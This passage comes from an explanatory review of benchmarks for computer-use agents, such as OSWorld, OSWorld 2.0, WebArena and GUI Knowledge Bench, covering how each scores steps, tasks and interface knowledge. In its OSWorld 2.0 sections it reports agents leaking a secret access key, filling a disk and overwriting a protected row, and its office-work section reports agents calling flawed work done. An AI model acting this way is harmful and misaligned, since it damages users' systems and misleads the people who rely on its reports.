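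Before each action, AndroidControl's annotators typed a short instruction for it, such as "set the hours to 6". Testers can therefore use the same screens in two settings. In the high-level setting, the model gets only the goal. In the low-level setting, it also gets the instruction for the current step, so it doesn't have to decide what to do next. The difference between the two scores roughly measures how much trouble the model has with that decision.

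*PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives results in both settings for several models and for the paper's own agent, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | Type match, with step instruction | Step success, with step instruction | Type match, goal only | Step success, goal only | Drop in step success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.3% | 19.4% | 63.1% | 21.2% | None |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 94.1% | 85.0% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 22.1 points |
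| InfiGUI-R1 | 96.0% | 92.1% | 82.7% | 71.1% | 21.0 points |
| UI-TARS-7B | 98.0% | 90.8% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 18.3 points |
| PrecogUI | 94.9% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 76.4% | 12.3 points |

UI-TARS-7B does better than PrecogUI when told each step but worse when it has to choose the steps, which suggests that it is better at carrying out actions and worse at planning. Given only the goal, PrecogUI gets 76.4% of steps right. If errors were independent, it would get every step of a five-step task right about 26% of the time, compared with 55% when given step instructions.

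The comparison is informative only for models that can carry out a step when told what it is. GPT-4o usually chose the right type of action but seldom got the details right, so telling it what to do did not change its step success.

For the other models, the drop probably overstates the difficulty of planning. A step instruction may name the control, which makes it easier to find. It also shows the model which route the annotator took. Without the instruction, a model can choose a different route that works just as well and still be marked wrong.

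Even so, choosing steps seems to be a separate skill. In *Empowering GUI Agents via Autonomous Experience Exploration and Hindsight Experience Utilization* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on low-level tasks scored 89.6% on such tasks but 18.8% on the corresponding high-level ones. Li, Bishop and colleagues also found that planning carries over less well to unfamiliar software than following given steps. In apps absent from its training data, their best model's score fell from 83.2% to 78.5% with step instructions, and from 70.8% to 58.5% with only the goal. One explanation is that a "Save" button looks much the same in every app, while the way to a particular setting has to be learned for each one.

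### Reference sequences and wasted steps

A plan can also succeed but take far too long. To measure this, *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) lists the fewest steps a person would need for every OSWorld task. Two graduate students worked out the sequences, often from the forum answers the tasks were based on. They checked each other's work and performed every sequence in the virtual machine until it passed OSWorld's checker. They allowed keyboard shortcuts but mostly avoided scripts, which ordinary users would not write.

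Each task has two reference sequences. One lists every action, and the other groups actions that need no new screenshot between them, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. Tasks in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc average 13.2 single actions but 4.5 groups, so an agent that takes a screenshot after every action takes about three times as many as it needs. Tasks in the image editor GIMP are shorter, averaging 2.8 single actions and 2.0 groups.

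Abhyankar and colleagues combine success and speed in a weighted efficiency score:

WES = [(1/n) × Σ rₜ × hₜ/aₜ] × (1 − f/S)

Here rₜ is 1 if the agent completed task t and 0 otherwise, hₜ is the number of steps in the human sequence, and aₜ is the number the agent took. The last factor lowers the score for time spent on failures, where f is the average number of steps in failed runs and S is the step limit. The best of the 16 agents tested, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, completed 41.4% of the tasks. Its efficiency score was 15.6% when measured against the single actions and 9.6% against the groups.

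They conclude that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Those figures are 41.4 divided by 15.6 and by 9.6, and they don't measure extra steps alone. Suppose an agent completes 40% of the tasks, always in the minimum number of steps, and its failed runs use half the step limit on average. Its efficiency score would be 20%, and dividing 40 by 20 would give twice as many steps as necessary, even though its successful runs had no extra steps. The waste in successful runs is therefore smaller than the published range.

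An agent can also take extra steps when its plan is correct. In a closer study of 39 tasks, the agent GTA1 used up 100 steps trying to open a folder in the code editor Visual Studio Code. Its planning model correctly chose the blue "Open" button, but a separate grounding model kept missing it. The same pattern appeared in 23% of GTA1's failures.

All these agents date from 2025 or earlier. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures agents' speed, several newer models have reported scores above human level on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, so the amount of waste may also have changed.

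### When a different route also works

OSWorld-Human counts steps without requiring particular ones, so an agent isn't penalized for taking a different route of the same length. Tests that match each step against a recording do penalize different routes, and the OSWorld paper criticizes them mainly for this.

Suppose the goal is to turn on Bluetooth, and the annotator went through the phone's settings menus. Model A uses the search box in Settings, which also works. Model B opens the Display menu, which is a mistake.

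| Recorded screen | Recorded action | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Tap "Connected devices" | Taps the search box | Taps "Display" |
| Connected devices | Tap "Connection preferences" | Matches | Matches |
| Connection preferences | Tap "Bluetooth" | Matches | Matches |

Both models score 67% on step success and fail on whole-sequence match. On a real phone, Model A would probably have finished the task, while Model B would have had to detect its mistake and go back before continuing.

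Training a model to match recordings can make it worse at choosing valid actions. *GUI-Libra* illustrates this with an invented example. At one decision, a model chooses the recorded action 20% of the time, a different valid action 70% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. After more training, the figures are 40%, 10% and 50%. Its matching score has risen from 20% to 40%, but its chance of choosing a valid action has fallen from 90% to 50%.

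It is harder to say how often this happens in practice. Li, Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring gives no credit for alternative routes. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, estimate that about 30% of AndroidControl has ambiguous tasks, several valid actions or wrong answers. In the goal-only setting, Qwen3-VL-235B scored about 60% on the original and 76.5% on their corrected version.

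That rise probably exaggerates the problem. Leung and colleagues looked for errors only in items that three chosen models, including this one, had all failed, so their corrections could raise those models' scores but hardly lower them. They also accepted any click inside the control's box, whereas the previous rule accepted only clicks at or very near the recorded point. Li, Bishop and colleagues had used the box from the start and others introduced the stricter rule later, so part of the rise may come only from reversing that change.

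Qu and colleagues found that several models matched recordings better when they did not reason in writing before acting. They suggest that the reasoning distracts models from precise execution. Models that reason more may also choose valid alternatives to the recorded steps more often, which step matching doesn't distinguish from mistakes.

### Giving credit for other routes

One remedy is to record more than one right answer. For AgentNetBench, the recorded-screen test in *OpenCUA* (2025), annotators list several acceptable actions at each step, and a model needs to match only one. *LiteGUI* (2026) does the same in training, rewarding the model according to its best match with any acceptable action. In the Bluetooth example, Model A would get full marks if the annotators had listed the search box.

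Even with a list of this kind, the model is still on the recorded route at the next step. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older people, instead merges several recordings of each task into a graph, where screens are points and actions are the links between them. An agent succeeds if it follows any path in the graph to the final screen and then declares the task finished. Model A could go on to type "Bluetooth" and tap the result if at least one annotator had done the same. It would still fail if it took a route that nobody recorded, such as the quick settings panel at the top of the screen.

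VideoGUI judges written plans, which allows for unanticipated routes. However, the judge works from one human plan and can't test the model's plan in a running program. It could give a high score to a plan that relies on a nonexistent menu item, or a low score to a shortcut it doesn't recognize.

A benchmark can also check subgoals instead of steps. *JARVISGUI* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) runs agents live and checks the result of each subtask, however the agent reached it. But depending on which subgoals are chosen, a benchmark can still penalize an agent for taking a different valid route. For example, *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues) treats sorting by price as a crucial step in buying the cheapest wireless mouse, but an agent could buy the right mouse by reading all the prices and picking the lowest.

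## How do task-level benchmarks decide whether the work was done?

A task-level benchmark checks the result an agent leaves behind and ignores the steps, which mostly avoids the problem of alternative routes. Its builders must define a finished job in advance, precisely enough for a program to check. Checking that Bluetooth is on means reading one setting, but a travel expense claim takes dozens of separate checks, and the builders must also decide whether an agent that passes most of them deserves any credit. OSWorld gives almost no credit for unfinished work, while its 2026 successor, OSWorld 2.0, reports one score with partial credit and one without.

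### One task from setup to verdict

Each OSWorld task has a configuration file that defines the starting state, the instruction and the check. Xie and colleagues print the file for a bookkeeping task, in which the agent has to enter a user's recent expenses in a spreadsheet. The test runs as follows:

1. The test software restores the virtual machine to a saved state, puts the spreadsheet and pictures of the receipts on its desktop, and opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc.
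2. The agent gets the instruction and a screenshot, and works until it declares the task finished or reaches the step limit.
3. The test software brings the spreadsheet's window to the front, copies the file out of the virtual machine and downloads a reference copy with the correct entries.
4. A function called compare_table compares particular cells in the two files, allowing for small differences, and returns the verdict.

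This function reads only the two spreadsheets, so an agent that deleted the receipts afterwards would still pass. Checkers for other tasks read different data. When the user asks the agent to remove Amazon's cookies, the checker looks for any that remain in the browser's cookie data. When the agent has to add recipients to a draft email, the checker reads the "To" field from the accessibility tree.

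The 369 tasks use 302 starting states, and many begin in the middle of a job, with files already open. Small changes to the starting state can sharply lower an agent's success rate. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which their GPT-4V agent succeeded about half the time, then moved the window, shrank it or cluttered the screen with unrelated programs. The success rate fell to between 15% and 37%. Newer agents are probably less fragile, but the result shows why every agent has to start from the same saved state.

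The step limit affects some newer agents more than it did UI-TARS. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), the company's copy of the official results, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. More steps do not always help. The older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% with 50 steps and 41.4% with 100.

Eight of OSWorld's 369 tasks involve Google Drive and sometimes fail to start because of network problems. Xie and colleagues let testers exclude these tasks if they report doing so, which is why some papers list 361 tasks for OSWorld. An agent that completes 300 of the other 361 tasks scores 83.1% if the eight are excluded, but 81.3% if they fail to start and count as failures.

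### Tasks that cannot be done

Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible. Some involve a feature the program no longer has, and others involve a feature that a real user wrongly believed it had. The agent passes these tasks only if it declares them infeasible.

An agent that immediately declared every task infeasible would therefore score 8.1%. In 2024, the best agent that worked from screenshots alone scored 5.8%. Current agents score so much higher that the infeasible tasks can account for only a small part of their results.

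Annotators can't easily be sure that a task is impossible. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), XLANG Lab's account of its repairs to the benchmark it maintains, describes a task about customising the background in Visual Studio Code. Annotators had marked the task infeasible because the built-in options were insufficient, but agents found an extension that did it. The lab has since added conditions such as "using only built-in features" to some instructions. An agent then has to recognise a limit on the permitted methods, which is a different skill from recognising that no method would work.

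### Checking the system, the web page or the trajectory

OSWorld's checkers can read files and settings because the testers control the whole machine. A website's important records are usually on someone else's server, where a checker can't read them directly. Testers can solve this by running the website themselves. WebArena, for example, is a benchmark with its own working copies of sites such as an online shop and a discussion forum.

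WebArena has 812 tasks built from 241 templates. In some, the agent must answer a question, and the checker compares its written answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, the answer must match exactly, contain certain phrases, or be judged by a language model to mean the same thing. Other tasks require a change to the site, such as a new forum post. For these, a program inspects the address and contents of the resulting page.

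A correct answer is weaker evidence that the work was done than a correct file. The agent may have guessed, or found the answer while changing something it should have left alone. Answers are easier to check, though. Xie and colleagues count five kinds of checking function in WebArena, compared with 134 in OSWorld. When they gave people 100 of the WebArena tasks, the participants got 88% right and took a median of 35 seconds per task, compared with 112 seconds in OSWorld.

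Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live public websites, where testers can't read the server's records and the right result may change from day to day. A language model therefore judges the agent's trajectory. It lists what the instruction requires, selects the relevant screenshots, and decides whether the agent met every requirement.

Judging an agent's trajectory and checking the final state can each miss errors, as OSWorld's Amazon cookie task shows. The trajectory would show the agent opening the privacy settings and pressing a delete button, but it might not show whether any Amazon cookies were left. OSWorld's checker finds out by reading the browser's data. But it looks only for Amazon's cookies, so an agent that also deleted every other site's cookies would pass. A model judging the trajectory could catch that mistake if the agent pressed "delete all". Model judges also make errors, so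 testers have to compare their verdicts with people's.

A model judge can also assess progress within a task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals, about nine per task, and uses 67,000 human annotations to align the judges with human judgments. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this method, compared with an 83.4% success rate on OSWorld. An agent can lose credit for a valid route when subgoals are checked, as in the ProBench shopping example, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the tasks are harder.

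### From 12% to 86% on OSWorld

In the original 2024 study, computer science students who had not used the programs before completed 72.4% of the tasks. The best agent, GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree without screenshots, completed 12.2%. On tasks that involved several programs, the students did as well as on the rest, completing 73.3%, but no agent exceeded 7.6%.

By mid-2025 agents had improved a great deal, and their developers were reporting faults in OSWorld. Some websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions were ambiguous, and some checkers rejected correct work. About ten people spent roughly two months working through some 300 reports, and XLANG Lab released the revised benchmark as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. One task, for example, asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent might or might not change the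 empty line between them, and the revised checker is meant to accept both.

The team mostly changed the checkers rather than the instructions, so that scores would stay roughly comparable with earlier ones. Some document checkers now give a score from 0 to 1 instead of pass or fail, so a "success rate" on OSWorld-Verified can include a little partial credit, though it is still very close to the share of tasks finished. The new version runs up to 50 virtual machines at once in the cloud, which cuts a full test from more than ten hours to minutes.

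The success rates in the table come from the original paper for 2024 and from Yutori for later dates. The last column matters because an agent that can run code doesn't have to do everything through the interface.

| Date | Agent | Success rate | Step limit | Could run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4 with accessibility tree | 12.2% | 15 | Through its Python actions |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | 60.8% | 150 | Yes |
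| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 100 | No |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, with ten attempts per task | 72.6% | 100 | Yes |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 100 | No |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 100 | Yes |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 100 | No |

Agent S3 was the first on this list to pass the human score, though it needed several attempts at each task. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had scored almost 14 points above the human score in a single run.

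The comparison with people is less exact than it appears. The human figure comes from the original version of the benchmark, and the faults that XLANG Lab later repaired may have lowered the students' scores. The students were also new to the software. Agents may now be better than such beginners at jobs that take about two minutes, but the figure doesn't measure how they compare with people who use the programs every day.

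Small differences near the top of the table are also weak evidence that one model is better than another. Claude Fable 5 leads Claude Opus 5 by 2.6 points, or about ten tasks, and the table has only one run of each. The two runs of another model, Holo3-35B-A3B, had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

### Jobs that take an hour and a half

By 2026, OSWorld was no longer a good measure of how far the best agents were from doing professional work. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) introduced a replacement in June, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, about 48 times the median for the first version. About 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, who studied the software and drew on tutorials, Reddit discussions and their own work experience.

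The builders host 31 websites themselves, including versions of an email service, a bank and a team chat. This keeps the pages from changing between tests and lets the checkers read the sites' records, much as in WebArena.

In one task, the agent has to submit a travel expense claim. It starts with a guide to the reimbursement system, which gives the account codes and attachment rules. The receipts and tickets are in the user's email, the charges are in the bank account, and some personal details appear only in an earlier claim. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes what it should claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

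A language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions using only a fixed set of facts about the task. In a visa task, weaker agents never asked for the missing financial evidence and submitted an incomplete application.

Both features are rare in the benchmark. Ten tasks are tagged for an environment that changes during the work, and six for asking the user. An agent that never looked at a new message or asked a question could still do well overall. Combining information from several sources is much more common, with 46 tasks.

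When the agent stops, the checkers test the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, so the order in which the agent met them doesn't matter. Ordinary programs do most of the checking. A language model answers yes-or-no questions about things that are hard to check with a program, such as whether an email suits the situation, and these judgements account for 11.5% of the total score.

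Some tasks also have a separate safety check for side effects. The benchmark reports these problems alongside the completion score but does not subtract them from it, so an agent can earn credit for work that a careful employer would reject. In one run, an agent uploaded a project to GitLab as requested, but the files included a secret access key. In another, the agent could see that the disk had about 398 MB left, but it downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk.

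### Why one agent can score both 21% and 55%

OSWorld 2.0 has two main measures:

binary completion = tasks with every checkpoint met / all tasks

partial score = average over all tasks of (credit earned / credit available)

Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the paper, had a binary completion rate of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8% in the same runs, which were limited to 500 steps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts binary completion, while Steel, a leaderboard site, ranks agents by partial score. Readers could form very different ideas of how well the agent works, depending on which score they see.

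A long checklist makes the two measures diverge, just as whole-sequence match falls when recorded tasks get longer. If an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each checkpoint, its expected partial score is 95%, but the chance of meeting all 27 checkpoints in a task is

0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25

or about 25%. To finish half of such tasks, it would need to meet each checkpoint 97.5% of the time, and to finish 90% of them, 99.6% of the time. A large gain in binary completion can therefore come from a small gain in reliability.

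Checkpoint results are correlated. If they were independent, an agent that met 54.8% of checkpoints would almost never finish a task with 27, since 0.548²⁷ is less than one in ten million. Claude Opus 4.8 finished about a fifth of its tasks, so the checkpoints it met must be concentrated in certain tasks. Some tasks are easier than others, and one misread amount can make an agent fail several checkpoints in the same task.

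The two figures together show how far the agent got when it failed. A finished task earns full credit, so the average credit on unfinished tasks is

(partial score − binary completion) / (1 − binary completion)

On the tasks it did not finish, Claude Opus 4.8 had an average partial score of (0.548 − 0.206) / (1 − 0.206), or about 43%. GPT-5.5, with 13.0% binary completion and an overall partial score of 49.5%, averaged about 42% on its unfinished tasks, so the two agents got about equally far. The paper similarly concludes that the Claude model's advantage is mainly in turning partial progress into finished tasks.

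Partial scores and binary completion can even rank the same model's settings differently. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a results page from a company that helped build the benchmark, lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at two levels of reasoning effort. Going from medium to maximum effort raised its partial score from 33.9% to 41.5% but lowered its binary completion from 9.3% to 8.3%. That drop is a single task, so it may be chance.

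Which measure is more useful depends on who has to deal with the unfinished tasks. If a person can easily spot and add what is missing from an expense claim, a half-finished claim may save time. If the person has to check every field to find one wrong number, the claim may save none. A partial score can't distinguish these cases, because it counts the checkpoints the agent met, not the work needed to repair the rest.

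Binary completion scores are noisier. With 108 tasks, a score of 20.6% has a margin of error of about ±7.6 points, so the 18.2% that the paper reports for Claude Opus 4.7 is not clearly worse.

### Why the agents failed

*OSWORLD 2.0* reviews the agents' trajectories and concludes that the agents could carry out individual actions but lost track of the job as a whole. Only a minority of the failures came from poor clicking or coding.

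In a purchase-order task, a chat message changed a rule while the agent was reading another request, and a later message changed the budget and the choice of vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the file intact but overlooked one person's approval. In other tasks, agents forgot details they had read much earlier, or submitted a form without checking its fields.

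Some failures were about timing. On a hotel booking site, an advertisement kept moving around the screen. The agent clicked where the close button had been in the screenshot, but the advertisement had moved. A person could close it easily, but an agent that sees one still image at a time has to predict the button's position or find some way around the advertisement.

Others involved specialised work, such as making a three-dimensional model of a support bracket from an engineering drawing. Agents read the dimensions and produced a plausible bracket, but its geometry was wrong.

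For three models, the team labelled each run by whether the agent handled a given difficulty, failed because of it, or never reached it, to avoid blaming difficulties the agent hadn't encountered. Agents did worst when they had to work out unstated facts, track many items, choose between conflicting records or notice changes. These labels are better evidence than overall scores by type of task, because many tasks carry several tags. But they depend on someone's reading of a long trajectory in which several things often went wrong.

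The paper also reports that agents spent less than 7% of their activity on recovering from errors and repairing them, and it predicts large gains from more self-correction. That may be right, but the comparison between models doesn't support it very well. MiniMax M3 spent the largest share of its activity on correction and completed only 4.6% of the tasks. An agent that makes many errors has more to repair, and repairs don't help if the agent misjudges what is wrong.

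Longer tasks were harder to finish. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. Even among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy. These percentages could come from as few as nine tasks, so they are only a rough guide.

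The step limit matters less for agents that can send several actions in one step. When the testers cut the limit from 500 steps to 150, binary completion fell from 13.9% to 4.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, which sent one action at a time, but stayed at 13.0% for GPT-5.5, which sends several together. Claude Opus 4.8 could also send several actions per step, but it still cost about $72 per task, or $7,800 for the whole benchmark.

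### Scores since June 2026

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 rose quickly in the second half of 2026. In September, OpenAI announced a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline subset, which leaves out the tasks that need internet access. This does not mean that the model finished 72.6% of the tasks, and the announcement did not include a binary score.

The table shows the strongest results that Steel and Snorkel AI listed by early December, with the paper's best result for comparison.

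| Agent | Binary completion | Partial score | Tested by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's builders | June version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI | 500 steps |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta | August version |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI | 500 steps |
| Claude Opus 5, another entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Listed by Snorkel AI | Difference not explained |
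| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Simular | Agent built from several components |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic | Modified tasks and grading |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not given | 69.2% | Google | Offline subset, best of three runs |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Not given | 70.5% | OpenAI | Offline subset |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI | Offline subset |

The table can't serve as a ranking because the test conditions differ too much. The benchmark's August version changed both tasks and grading, which may explain part of the rise in scores since June. Google reports the best of three runs, while Anthropic's partial score of 70.6% for Claude Opus 5 is an average of five. OpenAI's announcement has a cleaner comparison, with three models on the same version and subset. The partial scores were 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

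The highest binary figure, 44.3%, is especially uncertain. Snorkel AI's page lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same settings, once at that figure and once at 31.4%. Unrounded, the higher figure is 44.33%, which doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108. It would fit 43 out of 97, which suggests that some tasks are missing from that result. The best agents now probably finish between 30% and 45% of the tasks, compared with about 20% in June.

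GPT-6 Astra's binary completion rate could be anywhere in that range or slightly below it. Simular's agent has almost the same partial score and completed 28.3% of the tasks, but the second Claude Opus 5 entry completed 44.3% with a partial score only five points higher.

Neither site lists OSWorld 2.0 results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Snorkel AI does list both models' pass rates on Agents' Last Exam V1.1, another test of long professional tasks, at 47.5% for Astra and 46.9% for Fable. That test measures computer use less directly, since *OSWORLD 2.0* reports that only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam name graphical software as the main tool.

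Benchmarks of shorter office jobs have little left to measure. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026) covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, using only screenshots, clicks and key presses. Most of the lost points came from misreading values on the screen. The agents usually still reported the work as done, so someone who relied on their reports would miss most of the remaining mistakes.

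## How do knowledge-level benchmarks test what a model knows about interfaces?

A task-level checker can show that an expense claim is wrong, but not whether the agent misunderstood a field or clicked beside it. Knowledge-level benchmarks test for misunderstandings with questions, such as what a marked button does.

The main example is GUI Knowledge Bench, which has 3,483 questions covering 292 applications on the web, Android, iOS, macOS, Windows and Linux. Shi and colleagues took its screenshots from earlier benchmarks, YouTube tutorials and runs by a small UI-TARS model, and performed some of the rarer actions themselves.

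### Three kinds of knowledge

Shi and colleagues started from common ways in which agents fail, and divided the missing knowledge into interface, interaction and procedure knowledge.

Interface knowledge covers what a control does, what state the program is in, and what the layout means. One question shows Apple's Safari browser with a "What's New" panel over a grid of icons and asks whether the panel stops the user from clicking the icons. It doesn't, but OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered that it does.

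Interaction knowledge covers what actions do. In some questions, the model sees a screen with an action drawn on it and picks the screen that follows. In others, it sees the screens before and after an action and picks the action from seven options on a desktop computer or four on a phone. If a file on the desktop has opened in a new window, for example, the answer would be a double-click. Other questions give the type of action and ask for its details, such as the point clicked or the text typed.

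For procedure knowledge, the model either puts shuffled steps in order or decides from up to five screenshots whether a task is complete. In one question, the task was to remove the Freeform app from the Dock, the row of app icons on a Mac. The user had removed a different app, but GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 all judged the task complete.

### How the questions try to exclude other skills

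Shi and colleagues wanted a wrong answer to show that the model lacked knowledge. They marked the relevant control, offered fixed answers, and had annotators remove questions that needed several steps of reasoning. They also removed questions about interfaces and step order if a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, could answer them without the screenshot.

A stronger model may still answer some of the remaining questions from the text alone. GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, predicted the effect of an action correctly 27% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, but it put 92% of the step sequences in the right order. The order therefore probably didn't depend much on what was on the screen.

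Models score much higher when they can choose from a fixed set of answers. On a set of interface questions, o3 scored 85% with the options and 55% to 57% without them, depending on which model judged its answers. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 79% to between 47% and 49%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of recalling and expressing an answer unaided.

An agent at work has no list of answers to choose from, so the lower figures may better reflect the knowledge it can use. They could also be too low, because some questions make little sense without options. For example, the instructions for writing questions include one that asks which of several statements about the screen is correct.

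### Results for models from 2025

The table shows the scores of five of the 12 models tested, all from 2025. The number of questions in each sub-test can be calculated from the published percentages. Half of the questions are about interaction, so the overall score depends heavily on that part.

| Sub-test | Questions | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GUI-Owl-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
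| State of the program | 218 | 83.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 49.5% | 60.1% |
| Function of a control | 422 | 84.1% | 81.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 64.9% |
| Meaning of the layout | 155 | 88.4% | 82.6% | 60.0% | 59.4% | 63.2% |
| Effect of an action | 580 | 74.8% | 49.8% | 51.7% | 22.2% | 21.6% |
| Type of action | 587 | 76.0% | 70.2% | 50.6% | 59.1% | 55.4% |
| Details of an action | 577 | 45.8% | 43.3% | 39.3% | 34.3% | 36.0% |
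| Whether a task is complete | 635 | 69.4% | 70.3% | 16.2% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Order of steps | 309 | 95.5% | 91.6% | 48.9% | 55.3% | 39.8% |
| Overall | 3,483 | 73.3% | 66.5% | 45.2% | 44.3% | 40.7% |

The leading model, o3, knew what most controls do but was less reliable at judging whether a task was complete, which an agent must do to know when to stop. Models also tended to answer "click" when the right answer was another action, such as a double-click or right-click.

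Training on interfaces did not raise the overall scores of the small models. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored slightly below Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model ByteDance built it on, and GUI-Owl-7B, another model made for operating interfaces, scored lower still. Both scored below the 25% expected from guessing when they had to predict the effect of an action. This suggests that they had trouble with the question format, so their lower overall scores don't necessarily mean that they know less about software. Shi and colleagues likewise suspect that training on whole tasks made UI-TARS worse at following the instructions for structured questions.

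UI-TARS's apparent gains on procedure questions are doubtful for a similar reason. When asked whether a task was complete, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right only 16% of the time, well below the 33% expected from guessing between "yes", "no" and "unknown". For questions about the order of steps, the filter had removed those that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could answer without the screenshot, which lowered its score.

### Ordering steps and choosing coordinates

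The highest and lowest of o3's scores are the hardest to interpret. Putting steps in order resembles planning, but a model may be able to do it without knowing the program. "Click OK" can only come after the dialog opens, for example, and saving usually comes last, so a careful reader could often work out the order. A model that scores 95% on these questions may still be unable to write the steps itself.

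Questions about an action's details resemble grounding tests. Many wrong options are near misses, such as a point close to the one clicked, a drag that stops too soon, or typed text with one wrong letter. Shi and colleagues argue that the test excludes grounding because the model doesn't have to produce coordinates. But the model still has to see which mark lies on which control, and it has to read small text to spot a typing error in a screenshot.

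The scores on these questions are also unusually close together. o3 beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 47 points on the order of steps but by only 6 on details, so something other than knowledge may be limiting all the models' scores. The marks may be hard to see, or some questions may be ambiguous. GPT-5 chose correctly between two numbered marks 87% of the time in GUI-Primitives, which casts some doubt on the first explanation. Testing people on the same questions would show how many of the questions have a clear answer.

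### Newer models on similar questions

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tests models from 2026 in much the same way as the interaction questions. It uses 1,550 pairs of Ubuntu screenshots, taken just before and after a single action. The model names one of five types of action and supplies the details itself, rather than choosing from a list of complete answers.

Each type of action gets an F1 score from 0 to 1, which falls when the model misses an action of that type or reports one that didn't happen. The best model overall, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored 0.96 for clicks and 0.93 for typing, but 0.75 for drags and 0.66 for key presses. It identified the exact keys in 46% of the key-press items, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 33% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models are therefore still much better at recognising the type of action than at identifying exactly what it was.

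Models also do poorly at putting screenshots in order. When Pillai and colleagues gave models three screenshots from one recording, the best model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, correctly ordered 65% of the sets. In another 105 items, one of the three screenshots came from a different recording, and the model had to identify it and order the other two. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the right screenshot in 97% of these items but got the whole answer right in only 51%, because it ordered the other two barely better than chance.

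*EvoGUI* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness on websites. Models saw one screen and had to choose which of two others came next. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the best of 28 model configurations, was right 99.7% of the time when the wrong option came from a different session. Its score fell to 67.9% when the wrong option came from at least three steps later in the same session, and many models did no better than guessing on these questions. Recognising that a screen comes from the same session is evidently much easier for models than knowing what a particular click will lead to.

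The tendency to answer "click" also appears in this test. When UI-TARS-1.5-7B had to infer the action between two screens, it recognised 96% of the clicks, 17% of the typing and 1% of the selections from a list. Some of the errors may come from low image resolution, because Yang and colleagues shrank the screenshots to 512 pixels on the longer side. Doubling that size improved the results of all eight Qwen models they retested on this question.

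### Predicting what a control will do

*AutoGUI-v2* (2026) tests whether a model can predict in words what will happen if the user acts on a marked element. Of its 2,753 items, 1,235 are multiple-choice questions of this kind, and the rest ask the model to locate something from a description. Some wrong options describe what a similar-looking element on the same screen would do, and others describe an unrelated function. A model that judges an icon by its shape alone should tend to choose the lookalike's function.

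On single elements, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.3%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 66.9% and GPT-5 scored 66.5%. Gemini's three-point lead is weak evidence that it is the better model here, especially since it helped write the functional descriptions the benchmark relies on. Questions about larger regions, such as toolbars, were easier, and GPT-5 led with 88.1%. Models were best at predicting the result of typing and generally worst at predicting the result of hovering, which often brings up only a small label.

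The paper concludes that models confuse interface elements that look alike. That fits the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, which chose the function of a lookalike in 27.2% of the element questions and an unrelated function in 15.7%. But GPT-5's mistakes were almost evenly split, at 16.9% and 16.6%.

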